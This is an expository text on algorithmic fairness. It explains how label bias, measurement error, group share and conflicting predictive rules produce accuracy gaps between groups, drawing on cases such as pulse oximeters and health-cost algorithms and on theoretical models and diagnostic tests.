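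Khani and Liang also added random errors to real data on crime in 1,994 US communities, the grades of 20,798 law students and the grades of 649 secondary school students. For models that did not use group membership, the gap in average error between groups grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose features had similar averages. These data do not meet all the theory's assumptions, so they support the general pattern more than the exact formulas.

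### Pulse oximeters and skin color

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen level in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Doctors can check the estimate against a blood sample from an artery. At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, when an oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

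The same reading therefore means about three times the risk for a Black patient. Both risks are below one half, so a classifier that predicts the more likely outcome would make the same prediction for both groups. But doctors act on much smaller risks. If they ordered a blood test whenever the risk exceeded 5%, they would, based on the Michigan figures, test Black patients with this reading but not white patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a finding that target readings of 92% for white patients and 95% for Black patients reliably indicated enough oxygen.

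Setting a different oxygen target for each group can correct a constant overestimate. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters overestimated oxygen by an average of 3.5 points for white children and 4.3 points for Black children, with the same spread of errors. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that readings for Black patients in US veterans' hospitals had a larger average error and were also less consistent. Separate targets can't correct that inconsistency, so some of the gap between groups would remain even with the best target for each.

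This difference between rules may be partly due to too little data, because developers originally tested pulse oximeters on populations that were not racially diverse. More varied data at that stage could have improved the device, but training a classifier on more of its readings now will not remove the difference. Race is only a rough guide to skin pigmentation, so correcting the device is better than adjusting its readings by race. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends tests for new devices, partly because of concerns about pigmentation.

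### Health costs as a measure of need

US health systems use a commercial algorithm to select patients for extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualify automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th may qualify if their doctor agrees. The algorithm measures risk by predicting how much a patient's care will cost.

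Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This difference arises because unequal access to care leads to lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

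This is an annotation difference if the true condition is the need for care and the label is the cost of that care. Here the label hid a difference between groups, whereas the wrong labels in the earlier example of the sign created an apparent one. Cost seemed to be a good substitute for health by some measures of accuracy, and comparing predicted with actual costs might not have revealed a problem. The researchers found the difference when they used illness as the outcome.

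### Labelling policies

Sometimes the people who assign labels deliberately apply different criteria to different groups. Doctors have long used race to interpret lung function tests. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that Black patients disproportionately went without a diagnosis of lung disease. It also reports that a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that doctors should stop using race in this way. A model trained on older diagnoses could learn the abandoned policy as if it were a difference between patients.

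In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested how such differences affect models that outline objects in images. In one experiment, they used 30,000 photographs of faces with outlines already drawn. They left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank those of some of the women. They measured accuracy as the area inside both the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the area inside at least one of them.

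With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the gap between men and women was 5.5 points when measured against the original outlines and 11.4 points against the altered ones. With three quarters shrunk, the gap rose to 17.0 points against the original outlines but fell to 10.0 against the altered ones. An auditor who had only the altered outlines would have seen the gap narrow, although the true gap had about tripled.

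Parikh and colleagues also looked for label errors without using the original outlines. They trained models on part of the data and counted the pixels in the rest where a confident prediction disagreed with the label. When half of the women's outlines were altered, the suspected error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men. When all of them were altered, the signal weakened because the models had learned to draw small outlines for women. On photographs of skin lesions with ordinary human annotations, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. The gap might reflect worse annotations for darker skin, or lesions could be harder to outline on darker skin.

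### Subgroup separability

A classifier that is not given group membership can apply different rules to different groups only if its other inputs reveal the group. Jones and Glocker call the ease of telling groups apart "subgroup separability". The pooled probability at x is a mixture of the groups' rules, each weighted by the probability that a person with features x belongs to that group. If the features identify the group with certainty, the classifier can use that group's own rule. If they reveal nothing about the group, everyone with features x gets a mixture weighted by the groups' overall shares.

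In the example of the sign, 80% of people with it in A and 40% in B have a positive label. If B supplies 10% of the people with the sign and nothing in the scan reveals the group, the classifier predicts 76% for everyone with the sign. If the scan reveals the group, the classifier can predict 40% for those in B. When the labels are correct, 40% is the right prediction for B and 76% is far too high. But if the labels miss half of B's cases, the true probability in B is 80%, so the pooled prediction of 76% is nearly right.

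Jones and Glocker measured how separability varies in practice by training classifiers to recognize patients' groups from medical images. The AUROC for sex, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.64 for photographs of the retina, 0.72 for photographs of skin lesions and at least 0.98 for two collections of chest X-rays. A disease classifier for chest X-rays could therefore learn a separate rule for each sex without receiving sex as an input. However, these figures don't measure how much of the information about sex in the images a disease classifier actually uses.

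In Jones and Glocker's mislabelling experiment, accuracy fell significantly only where a model could predict group membership with an AUROC above 0.9. In one collection of chest X-rays, accuracy also fell for men, although only women's X-rays were mislabelled. Jones and Glocker suspect that the model learned a separate rule for each sex, which left it with fewer examples to learn each rule from.

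### Whether to respect a difference learned from data

A classifier arguably should not use a group-specific rule learned from biased labels, because the rule does not reflect a real difference between groups. In the health-cost case, hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a model that included race could predict costs more accurately by giving Black patients even lower scores. Adding group as a feature resolves a genuine conflict between predictive rules, but here it would make the selection of patients worse.

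A group-specific rule can be useful when the features contain errors but the outcomes are recorded correctly. For example, oximeter readings are misleading for many Black patients, but their higher risk at a given reading is real. Until better devices are available, ignoring this difference would leave more of these patients without treatment. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, however, a group-specific rule reproduces the error.

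In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference would still exist there. This helps with labelling errors that a hospital plans to correct, but it requires first deciding what counts as unbiased. Asking only whether the difference will persist after deployment is not enough. The difference in health spending may well persist, but the program is meant to help people who are ill.

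Statistical tests can detect that two rules differ, but they cannot identify the cause without further assumptions. Kusner and Loftus make this point in an article reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, and recommend experiments and expert knowledge. For example, researchers could show doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group, and compare the treatments they recommend. Other causes call for other evidence:

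| Possible cause | Evidence from outside the data set | If this is the only cause, can one rule suit both groups? |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is more common in one group | A survey that includes people who never reach a clinic | Only where the features settle the diagnosis |
| The condition presents differently | Independently confirmed diagnoses, with the same equipment and at the same stage | Not in general with these features |
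| An unmeasured variable differs | The missing variable, for a sample of each group | Yes, once the model receives it |
| Everyone's features are equally noisy | Repeated measurements of the same people | Yes, for the true values |
| A device misreads one group | A more accurate reference measurement | Yes, for the true values |
| The label is a poor substitute for the outcome | A direct measure of the outcome | Yes, for the outcome itself |
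| Labelling policies differ | New labels under one policy, from people who do not know the group | Yes, for the true condition |

Knowing in advance which group's labels are more reliable can greatly reduce the gap. When half of the women's outlines were too small, Parikh and colleagues reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 by setting their model to draw everyone's outlines in the style used for men. When the procedure instead chose the group with the lower training loss as the more reliable one, the gap fell only to 4.2 points. A group's loss may also be low because its images are easier rather than because its labels are better.

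## Models in which size and conflict can be varied separately

Evidence from outside a data set can show why two groups' predictive rules differ, but it does not show how much of the gap in accuracy between the groups comes from that difference, because real groups tend to differ in several ways at once. For example, drug trials included few women for many years, and researchers often justified this by arguing that women's data vary more. If predictions of a drug's effects are less accurate for women, the cause could be the small number of women in the trials, greater variability in their data, a different response to the drug, or all three.

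In artificial populations like Haider and colleagues' simulated applicants, researchers can change one of these causes while holding the others fixed. If the population is simple enough, they can also calculate the gap from equations instead of training thousands of classifiers.

### The teacher-mixture model

In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe a population of two groups. Each group forms a cloud of points in a space with d features, normally distributed and equally wide in every direction. The clouds' centers are close together, so they overlap heavily. Each group has its own true rule, or "teacher", which labels a person positive if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a cut-off. The labels contain no noise. A single linear classifier learns from n labelled examples that don't include group membership.

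The main parameters of this teacher-mixture model are:

- The group share is the smaller group's fraction of the examples.
- Rule similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two groups' true weights. It is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
- Group variance is the width of a group's cloud.
- Group-label correlation measures how far the line between the two centers points in the direction of the true rules. If it is positive, one group tends to have more positive members than the other.
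- Data per dimension is n/d, the number of examples per feature.

Each group's cut-off can also vary, which changes that group's base rate. The main measure is the accuracy ratio, the smaller group's accuracy divided by the larger group's. The paper compares this ratio with 0.8, by analogy with a rule of thumb from US employment law.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculate the accuracies with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that applies when n and d are both very large and their ratio is fixed. A few numbers, including the trained classifier's intercept and how closely its weights align with each group's rule, then determine its accuracy. These numbers hardly depend on which examples are in the training set, and a small system of equations gives their values.

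This calculation is not rigorous, because it works with several copies of the learning problem and then extrapolates to zero copies, a step that has no general justification. But mathematicians have proved that the method gives exact answers for several similar problems with convex losses, and its predictions for the teacher-mixture model matched simulations.

### Group share and rule similarity

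Suppose, as a simplification, that the clouds have the same center and width, both rules pass through that center, and data are unlimited. The two rules then disagree on a fraction of people equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At a rule similarity of 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the rules conflict for 14% of people; at 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and they conflict for a third.

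A classifier that ignores group is wrong for one group wherever the rules conflict, so the two error rates add up to at least the fraction of people for whom this happens. Group share influences how the errors split between the groups. If the classifier minimizes squared error, its weights are an average of the groups' true weights in proportion to their shares, which gives these accuracies:

| Small group's share | Rule similarity | Accuracy, small group | Accuracy, large group | Accuracy ratio |
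|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 87.0% | 98.6% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 89.9% | 95.7% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 92.8% | 92.8% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 69.6% | 97.1% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 76.1% | 90.6% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 1 |

The ratio falls below 0.8 only when the group is small and the rules are very different. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find the same pattern with limited data, separate centers and cross-entropy loss. When the groups are the same size, their accuracies are equal because swapping the groups leaves the problem unchanged, as in the first condition of Haider and colleagues' admissions experiment. These equal accuracies are not necessarily high. With a similarity of 0.5, balancing the groups raises the small group's accuracy by about 14 points and lowers the large group's by the same amount.

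The paper also includes an experiment in which the researchers varied the groups' shares of the CelebA training photographs. Accuracy was again higher for whichever group was in the majority.

### Gaps with identical rules

The trained classifier can be less accurate for the smaller group even when both groups have the same rule, so that one linear classifier could classify everyone correctly. This happens when group and label are correlated, and the gap is larger when data are scarce.

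The correlation affects base rates. Suppose the two centers lie on opposite sides of the shared boundary, each 0.5 units from it, and both clouds have a standard deviation of 1. Then 69% of one group and 31% of the other are positive. If the second group supplies 90% of the examples, most of the training labels are negative. A classifier whose weights are still imprecise can fit the large group by lowering its intercept, which makes it predict "negative" too often for the small group. This is a plausible reason for the gap. It also explains why more data help, since the classifier relies less on the intercept as its estimated weights become more accurate.

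This gap disappears at every group share if the correlation is zero, the groups have the same spread, and a boundary passes through their centers. So a small share alone is again not enough to cause a gap.

### Groups with different spreads

If one group's cloud is wider than the other's, giving the groups equal shares of the data no longer equalizes their accuracies, and the classifier is generally more accurate for the group with the narrower cloud. A group that supplies only 10% of the data can have higher accuracy than the group that supplies the other 90% if its cloud is narrow enough.

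Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain that a tightly concentrated group needs fewer examples. Such a group can also be easier to classify. If a group's center is 0.5 units from the boundary and its standard deviation is 1, giving every member the same label is correct for 69% of them. If the variance is a tenth as large, the same label is correct for 94%. A concentrated group's advantage may therefore have little to do with how well its examples represent it.

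The paper applies this result to drug trials and concludes that women might need to be more than half of the participants for a classifier to work equally well for both sexes. Extra examples of the wider group would help most if both sexes followed the same rule, because enough data would then remove all errors in this noiseless model. If the rules conflicted, extra examples would also pull the classifier towards the wider group's rule and make it less accurate for the other group.

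### Positive transfer

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also compare pooled and separate classifiers for a group with a 10% share. When the rules are similar enough, the small group does better with the pooled classifier, an effect called positive transfer. The large group also benefits at intermediate amounts of data, but not when data are plentiful. With very little data, pooling may not help the small group, because the classifier overfits, which hurts the small group more.

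The earlier regression example shows why both rule similarity and the amount of data matter. With 950 members of group A, 50 of group B and 20 features, a separate model for B had an extra squared error of 69% of the noise variance v. Now let the groups' weights differ, and write D for the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. The pooled model's extra error for B is about

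v · d/n + (n_A/n)² · D

The first part is the estimation error, 2% of v, and the second is the error caused by conflict. Pooling is better for B when D is below about 0.74v. With ten times as many examples from each group, the extra error of B's separate model falls to 4.2% of v, and pooling is better only if D is below about 0.044v.

Two groups can therefore benefit from pooling while their data are scarce and do better with separate classifiers once they have more data, even though the groups themselves have not changed. Group A has little to gain from pooling at any stage because it has plenty of examples of its own.

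### The amplification ratio

The teacher-mixture model has noiseless labels and a classifier with a fixed number of parameters. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) vary both the noise and the number of parameters in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Each group's features are normally distributed with mean zero, but one group's features can vary by different amounts and in different directions from the other's. Each group also has its own true weights and noise variance.

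Their error measure for a group is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the prediction of the group's true rule. Noise in the test outcomes does not count, so noise matters only because it makes the rule harder to learn. They define three quantities:

- The separate gap is the difference between the groups' errors when each group has its own model.
- The pooled gap is the difference between the groups' errors under one model trained on both.
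- The amplification ratio is the pooled gap divided by the separate gap. Subramonian and colleagues say that a model amplifies bias if this ratio is above 1.

Their formulas are exact in the limit where the numbers of features, examples and model parameters all grow in fixed proportion. Unlike the replica calculation, the derivation is rigorous. It uses free probability, a theory of large random matrices.

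The ratio does not separate group size from conflict, because having few examples also increases the error of the small group's own model. With 950 and 50 examples from identical groups, the separate gap is 67% of v and the pooled gap is zero, so the ratio is zero.

### How group share and rule difference enter

The full formulas are long, but they become simple when examples far outnumber features and there is no penalty. Let w be B's share of the data, let V_A and V_B be the variances of each feature in the two groups, and let D now be the squared distance between the groups' true weights. (This equals the earlier D when the features have a variance of 1.) The pooled weights are an average of the groups' true weights, in proportion to share times feature variance. The errors are

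error for A = V_A · (w · V_B)² · D / [(1 − w) · V_A + w · V_B]²

error for B = V_B · ((1 − w) · V_A)² · D / [(1 − w) · V_A + w · V_B]²

If both variances are 1, these become w² · D and (1 − w)² · D, and the pooled gap for a smaller group B is

(1 − 2w) · D

The gap is the difference between the groups' shares of the data multiplied by D, the difference between their rules. If group B supplies 10% of the data, the gap is 0.8D. The gap is zero if the groups are equal in size or if their rules are the same. Ma and colleagues' lower bound on the equal opportunity gap has a similar form, although their theorem concerns classifiers and needs further conditions.

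This calculation leaves out noise in the test outcomes. If the error measure includes that noise, it may be impossible to close the gap by changing the shares. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* gives a condition for linear models under which each group has lower error than the other when the model uses that group's best rule. The difference in noise between the groups must be no larger than the loss from using the other group's rule. If B's noise exceeds A's by more than that loss, B has the higher error even when the shared model follows B's rule exactly.

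### Amplification in balanced data

Suppose the groups are equal in size, D is 1, and the features have a variance of 2 in A and 1 in B. The pooled model then lies closer to A's rule, and its error is 0.22 for A and 0.44 for B. Separate models would have almost no error with this much data, so the pooled gap is entirely due to conflict and the amplification ratio is very large. The gap would close if B supplied about 59% of the data, and both errors would then be 0.34.

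Subramonian and colleagues examine the same variances and rule difference with limited data and equal noise. For ordinary ridge regression with almost no penalty, the ratio is above 1 for every number of features they plot. It is highest when there are far fewer features than examples and when there are about as many features as examples.

A ratio above 1 does not necessarily mean that pooling harms anyone, as another of their examples shows. The groups are equal in size, but B's features vary in far more directions than A's. Each group has more examples than there are features, there is no penalty, and the difference between the rules contributes almost nothing to the error. If v_A and v_B are the noise variances and n_g is the number of examples per group, the errors are approximately:

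| | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | v_A · d/(n_g − d) | v_B · d/(n_g − d) |
| Pooled model | 0 | v_B · d/(n_g − d) |

Pooling removes almost all of A's error and leaves B's unchanged. The separate gap is proportional to the difference between v_A and v_B, and the pooled gap is proportional to v_B. With c = v_B/v_A, the amplification ratio is therefore c/|c − 1|. This is above 1 whenever c is greater than one half, and it is infinite when the groups are equally noisy, even though pooling has helped A and not harmed B. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a pooled model harms a group, so one has to compare that group's error under both models.

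### Model size, regularization and training time

To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues use a simplified neural network with m trained parameters. It combines the d features into m random mixtures and learns one weight for each. In balanced data with more features than examples, the pooled gap is largest when m equals the total number of examples. At that size the model can just barely fit every training example, which makes its weights unstable. Separate models have only half the examples each, so their gap peaks at half that size, and the ratio falls below 1 there. The same data can produce a ratio above 1 at a larger model size.

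When features outnumber examples, the ratio stays above 1 even for very large models. With fewer features than examples, the pooled gap generally shrinks as the model grows, then levels off.

The effects of regularization and training time also depend on model size. Training a linear model for a time t has roughly the same effect as a ridge penalty of 1/t, so a strong penalty corresponds to stopping early. With three features for every four examples, the theory gives the following pattern:

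| Model size | Strong penalty or short training | Weak penalty or long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters than examples | Ratio near 1 | Ratio generally below 1 |
| About as many parameters as examples | Ratio near 1 | Ratio falls below 1, then rises above it |
| More parameters than examples | Ratio near 1 | Ratio generally above 1 |

In the middle row, an intermediate penalty or training time gives the lowest ratio. A ratio near 1 is not always desirable, though. A very strong penalty also produces one, because every model then predicts almost zero for everyone, whether it was trained on the groups together or separately. Subramonian and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the ratio against the overall error when choosing a penalty.

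### Shared rules in ridge regression

The ridge theory can also predict an error gap between groups that have the same true weights. In one set of calculations, group A supplies 90% of the data, but some fraction of the features, such as half, never vary in A, so the model can learn their weights only from B's examples. B's error can then stay higher than A's no matter how large the model is. This resembles the own-example term in Rolf and colleagues' scaling law.

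When groups differ only in the variance of their features, the ratio between their errors can be arbitrarily large. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) studies groups with the same true weights and no noise. B's features vary in the same directions as A's but with ε times the variance, where ε is less than 1, and B's squared error is then ε times A's.

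This gap largely reflects the different scales of the two groups' outcomes. The variance of B's true outcomes is also ε times that of A's, so each group's error is exactly the same fraction of its outcome variance. An auditor who looked only at squared error would report a large gap, even though the model predicts both groups' outcomes equally well relative to their variance.

Group size has a larger effect on the best model size. The error peaks when the number of parameters equals the total number of examples, and again when it equals the number in the wide group alone. The narrow group contributes so little to the loss that the model behaves at first as if it had only the wide group to fit. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob confirmed this with 500 images from each of two collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, after shrinking the pixel values of one group. When the unshrunk images made up 25%, 50%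 or 75% of the data, the extra peak appeared near 125, 250 or 375 parameters. The images were real, but the outcomes came from an artificial linear rule, and the models had almost no penalty.

### The Colored MNIST check

Subramonian and colleagues tested one prediction on a convolutional network, which is a nonlinear model. They trained it to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They colored each digit red or green at random and treated the colors as groups. In the training data, they flipped 5% of the labels of red digits and 25% of the labels of green digits. The two groups therefore had the same size, similar features and the same best predictions, but different amounts of label noise.

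The theory predicts a large separate gap, because a model trained only on green digits learns from much noisier labels. It predicts almost no pooled gap, because one model learns a single rule for both colors and the cleaner red labels help it classify the green digits. As predicted, over ten repetitions of the experiment, the network's pooled gap stayed fairly low during training and the separate gap was noticeably larger, so the ratio of pooled to separate gap was below 1. Making the green labels noisier generally widened the separate gap, while the pooled gap remained low.

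This is evidence for positive transfer between groups with unequal noise. It does not test amplification or conflict, because the true rules were identical and the groups were balanced. One would also expect a small pooled gap without the theory, since color had nothing to do with a digit's shape. The check on model size, with 5% noise in both groups, was less successful. The pooled gap fell and leveled off as the network grew, as predicted, but the separate gap did not shrink. The simplified argument used for the first prediction cannot explain this.

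### Where the two models differ

| | Teacher-mixture model | Ridge theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Positive or negative | A number |
| Error measure | Fraction of wrong labels | Squared distance from the true rule's prediction |
| Cloud centers | Can differ | The same |
| Spread of features | Equal in every direction within a group | Can differ by direction |
| Noise in training outcomes | None | Can differ by group |
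| Model size | Fixed | Can vary |
| Derivation | Replica method, checked by simulation | Proof in the high-dimensional limit |

Both models produce gaps in balanced data, but they give different results for which group a difference in spread harms. In the teacher-mixture model, the narrower group generally has higher accuracy. In ridge regression with plenty of data and conflicting rules, the wider group has lower error because it pulls the shared weights towards its own rule. If the rules are the same, the wider group has higher squared error. Finding that the more variable group does worse is therefore weak evidence about the cause of a gap.

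The linear learners also cannot infer a person's group from the features and switch to that group's rule, which a neural network might do with chest X-rays. The models may therefore exaggerate the harm from conflicting rules when group membership is easy to tell from the features. The true rules in these models are always linear, so a linear learner with all the features can express any rule the groups share. The models therefore cannot reproduce a gap that arises because a shared rule is too complicated for the learner to express, as in the earlier example with a single threshold.

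Assuming normal distributions is another simplification. The teacher-mixture model ignores correlations between features within a group. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived a remedy from this model, coupled networks, but warn that more complex correlations in real data might make it less effective. The ridge theory allows correlations within a group but requires both groups' features to vary along the same set of directions, though the amounts can differ. It also does not cover missing values, which are common in medical and financial records and may be more common for one group than another.

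## Tests that tell the two sources apart

Researchers know each group's true rule in simulated populations, but with real data they have to infer the source of a gap from how it changes when they alter the training data, the model or the comparison.

The gap may be due to chance. If a test set contains 25 positive members of a group and a classifier finds 15 of them, the estimated true positive rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 19 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a group with only a few test cases may never give conclusive evidence, however large the observed gap. To account for this uncertainty, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces a fixed cut-off for unfairness with one that depends on group size.

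### Downsampling the larger group

A simple test is to discard random members of the larger group until the groups are equal in size, then retrain the classifier and measure the performance gap between them on the same test set as before. A smaller gap does not by itself show that the smaller group had too few examples.

Downsampling the larger group increases the smaller group's weight in the average loss but leaves its number of examples unchanged, so a shortage of examples would not explain an improvement in the smaller group's accuracy. According to Ma and colleagues' formula, with unlimited data and a flexible model class, extra weight changes predictions only where the groups' rules differ. The likely causes of an improvement are therefore conflicting rules, a model class that cannot express a shared rule, or training that stopped too soon.

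The gap can also shrink because the larger group's predictions get worse. In the earlier regression with 950 members of group A, 50 of group B and an intercept for each group, the extra error was 2.1% of the noise variance for A and 4.0% for B. If group A is downsampled to 50 members, the same formula gives about 22% for both. Downsampling closes the gap but makes predictions worse for everyone, so one has to look at each group's error as well as the difference.

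If an accuracy gap remains after downsampling, conflicting predictive rules may still be the cause. In the earlier example with one binary feature, the pooled classifier followed A's rule until two thirds of the data came from B, so raising B's share from 10% to 50% left the 60-point gap unchanged.

### Training separate classifiers

Another test is to train a classifier for each group and compare it with the pooled classifier on that group's test cases. If the rules conflict, the separate classifiers should be more accurate, provided they have enough data. If the groups share a rule that the pooled classifier can learn, separate training has little benefit and leaves each classifier with less data.

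The difficulty is that separate training removes the conflict and shrinks the sample at the same time. *To Split or Not to Split* derives bounds on the benefit of separate training, with a sample-size term of roughly

√(D / n)

where n is the size of the smaller group and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the model class is. For a linear classifier with 20 features, D is 21, so this term is about 0.65 with 50 examples and 0.05 with 8,000. These values leave out constants, but they show how quickly the problem shrinks as data accumulate.

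The same researchers tested separate training on 40 general-purpose data sets with 8,000 to 10,000 data points in each group. Not all the data were about people, and they simply used the first two-valued feature in each data set to define the groups. When the separate classifiers made similar predictions, separate training helped little. It helped a lot in two data sets where the classifiers disagreed even though the groups had similar features.

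When both the classifiers and the features differed, separate training helped logistic regression in every data set but helped decision trees little in some. A benefit from separate training can therefore mean that the pooled model was too simple, as in the earlier example with a single threshold. Repeating the test with a more flexible model can help check for this.

### Holding the sample size fixed

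A cleaner comparison fixes the number of training examples and changes only which group they come from. Suppose a dataset has 1,800 examples from group A and 200 from group B. We can train one model on B's 200 examples, a second on 200 of A's and a third on 100 from each, then test all three on new members of B. None of the models should receive group membership as a feature. If the groups share the same rule and have similar features and noise, the models should do about equally well. If the rules conflict, the error for B should rise as A's examples replace B's.

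The table gives approximate results for a linear regression with 20 features, as percentages of the noise variance. The average squared difference between the two rules' predictions is 10% of that variance.

| Training examples | Estimation error for B | Error for B from conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from B | 11.2% | 0% | 11.2% |
| 100 from each group | 11.2% | 2.5% | 13.7% |
| 200 from A | 11.2% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
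| 1,800 from A and 200 from B | 1.0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |

Comparing 200 examples from B with 200 from A reveals the conflict, which accounts for most of the error in the last row. The usual test compares the first and last rows, and its result would look like evidence against conflict because separate training makes B's predictions worse. The last row also shows that pooling is still the better choice for B with this much data.

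This design needs several random draws at each mix, because a single draw can be misleading. It also needs groups with similar features. Otherwise, a model trained on A may do badly on B because its training data included few people like B's members, even if both groups follow the same rule. The experiments on 40 data sets come close to this design because their groups were large and similar in size, but the pooled classifiers still had about twice as many examples as the separate ones.

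### Both tests on surgical patients

Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, tried both downsampling and separate training on the same data. The data covered 52,499 adults who had surgery at a St. Louis hospital between 2012 and 2016. Five types of classifier used information available before surgery to predict acute kidney injury and death within 30 days.

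| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,207 | 39,838 | 26,206 | 25,897 |
| Died within 30 days | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 6.5% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 7.8% |

Reducing the number of white patients to match the number of Black patients did not remove the differences in error rates and widened several of them. The false negative rate, the fraction of patients with a complication whom the classifier missed, fell for Black patients but rose for white patients. Training separate classifiers reduced the differences somewhat.

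Tripathi and colleagues also compared simple and flexible models. They expected a shortage of examples to hurt flexible models most, and patterns carried over from the larger group to hurt simple models most. But after downsampling, performance varied most for logistic regression, the simplest model. In the separate-training test, they found no consistent difference between logistic regression and random forests, which average many decision trees.

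These results are modest evidence for conflict. Black patients' false negative rate fell without any additional Black patients in the data, so the shortage of examples cannot have been the whole problem. However, downsampling also removed most of the deaths the classifiers could learn from. The rates in the table imply about 1,630 deaths among Black and white patients before downsampling and about 620 afterwards. Balancing also had little disparity to correct, because error rates for kidney injury and false negative rates for death hardly differed by race.

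The clearest gap was between women and men. All the classifiers missed kidney injuries more often in women and gave women fewer false alarms. Group size can't explain this, because the two groups were almost the same size. One possible explanation is women's lower rate of kidney injury. A group with a lower base rate can have lower true and false positive rates even when the same predictive rule holds for both groups, as in the example of the thieves. Removing sex from the inputs did not close the gap.

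### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag divide each group's error into three parts. They imagine training the same method on many random training sets of the same size and comparing the resulting predictions for a person with features x in group a. Two reference predictions are needed:

- The optimal prediction, y*(x, a), has the lowest expected loss for people with those features in that group.
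- The main prediction, ỹ(x, a), is the average prediction of the trained models when the loss is squared error, or their majority vote when it counts wrong labels.

They then define the three parts:

- Noise is the expected loss of the optimal prediction.
- Bias is the loss of the main prediction measured against the optimal prediction.
- Variance is the average loss of the trained models' predictions measured against the main prediction.

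Averaging over a group's members gives its noise N, bias B and variance V. The group's expected error is N + B + V, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

These terms are plain averages for squared error, but some need weights when the error is the rate of wrong labels. Variance is subtracted where the main prediction is not optimal, because a model that departs from the majority there makes the optimal prediction. Noise is multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of trained models that make the optimal prediction.

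Chen and colleagues associate differences in variance with sample size or the spread of the features, differences in bias with an unsuitable model class, and differences in noise with missing features. Neither group size nor conflicting rules corresponds to just one of these terms. Having few examples raises a group's variance, but when rules conflict, making up a small share of the data can also raise the group's bias, even with unlimited data. Conflict appears as bias if the classifier isn't given group membership. If the classifier is given group membership, much of the difficulty appears as variance instead, because it has to learn the parts of the rule specific to each group from fewer examples. Stopping training too soon can also cause bias.

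The weights can make the accounting for wrong labels hard to interpret. In the binary-feature example with equal groups, the pooled classifier is wrong for 10% of A and 70% of B. All of A's error is noise. B has a bias of 100 points, because the main prediction is never optimal for its members, and a noise term of −30 points. The decomposition therefore splits the 60-point gap into 100 points of bias and −40 of noise, whereas comparing separate classifiers gave 40 points of conflict and 20 of noise.

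Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but bias and noise are harder to separate. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two models on the same data, since noise does not depend on the model and cancels out when one model's error is subtracted from the other's. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate when error is the share of wrong predictions, because the weight on the noise then depends on how often each model makes the optimal prediction.

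### Extrapolating learning curves

A learning curve shows how error changes with the amount of training data. Chen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of increasing size and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error_g = α_g · n_g^(−β_g) + δ_g

One test is to train the classifier on random subsets of increasing size and measure the performance gap between groups. If too few examples from a group cause the gap, it should shrink as the data grow. If conflicting predictive rules cause it and the classifier does not receive group membership, the gap should level off, because random subsets leave each group's share of the data unchanged. Differences between groups in noise or base rates can also make it level off.

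On the Adult census data, a random forest missed 44.8% of women with high incomes and 38.8% of men with high incomes. The false positive rates were 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates fell by 40%. Chen and colleagues projected that, with unlimited data, the gaps would be about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

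More data would therefore help with the first gap but probably not with the second, which was already at 0.078. The first estimate is rough, because the margin of error for women's false negative rate was 6.4 points, slightly more than the gap. The projected gaps also need not come from conflicting rules, because the groups differed in other ways. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes, and one method gave noise estimates of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

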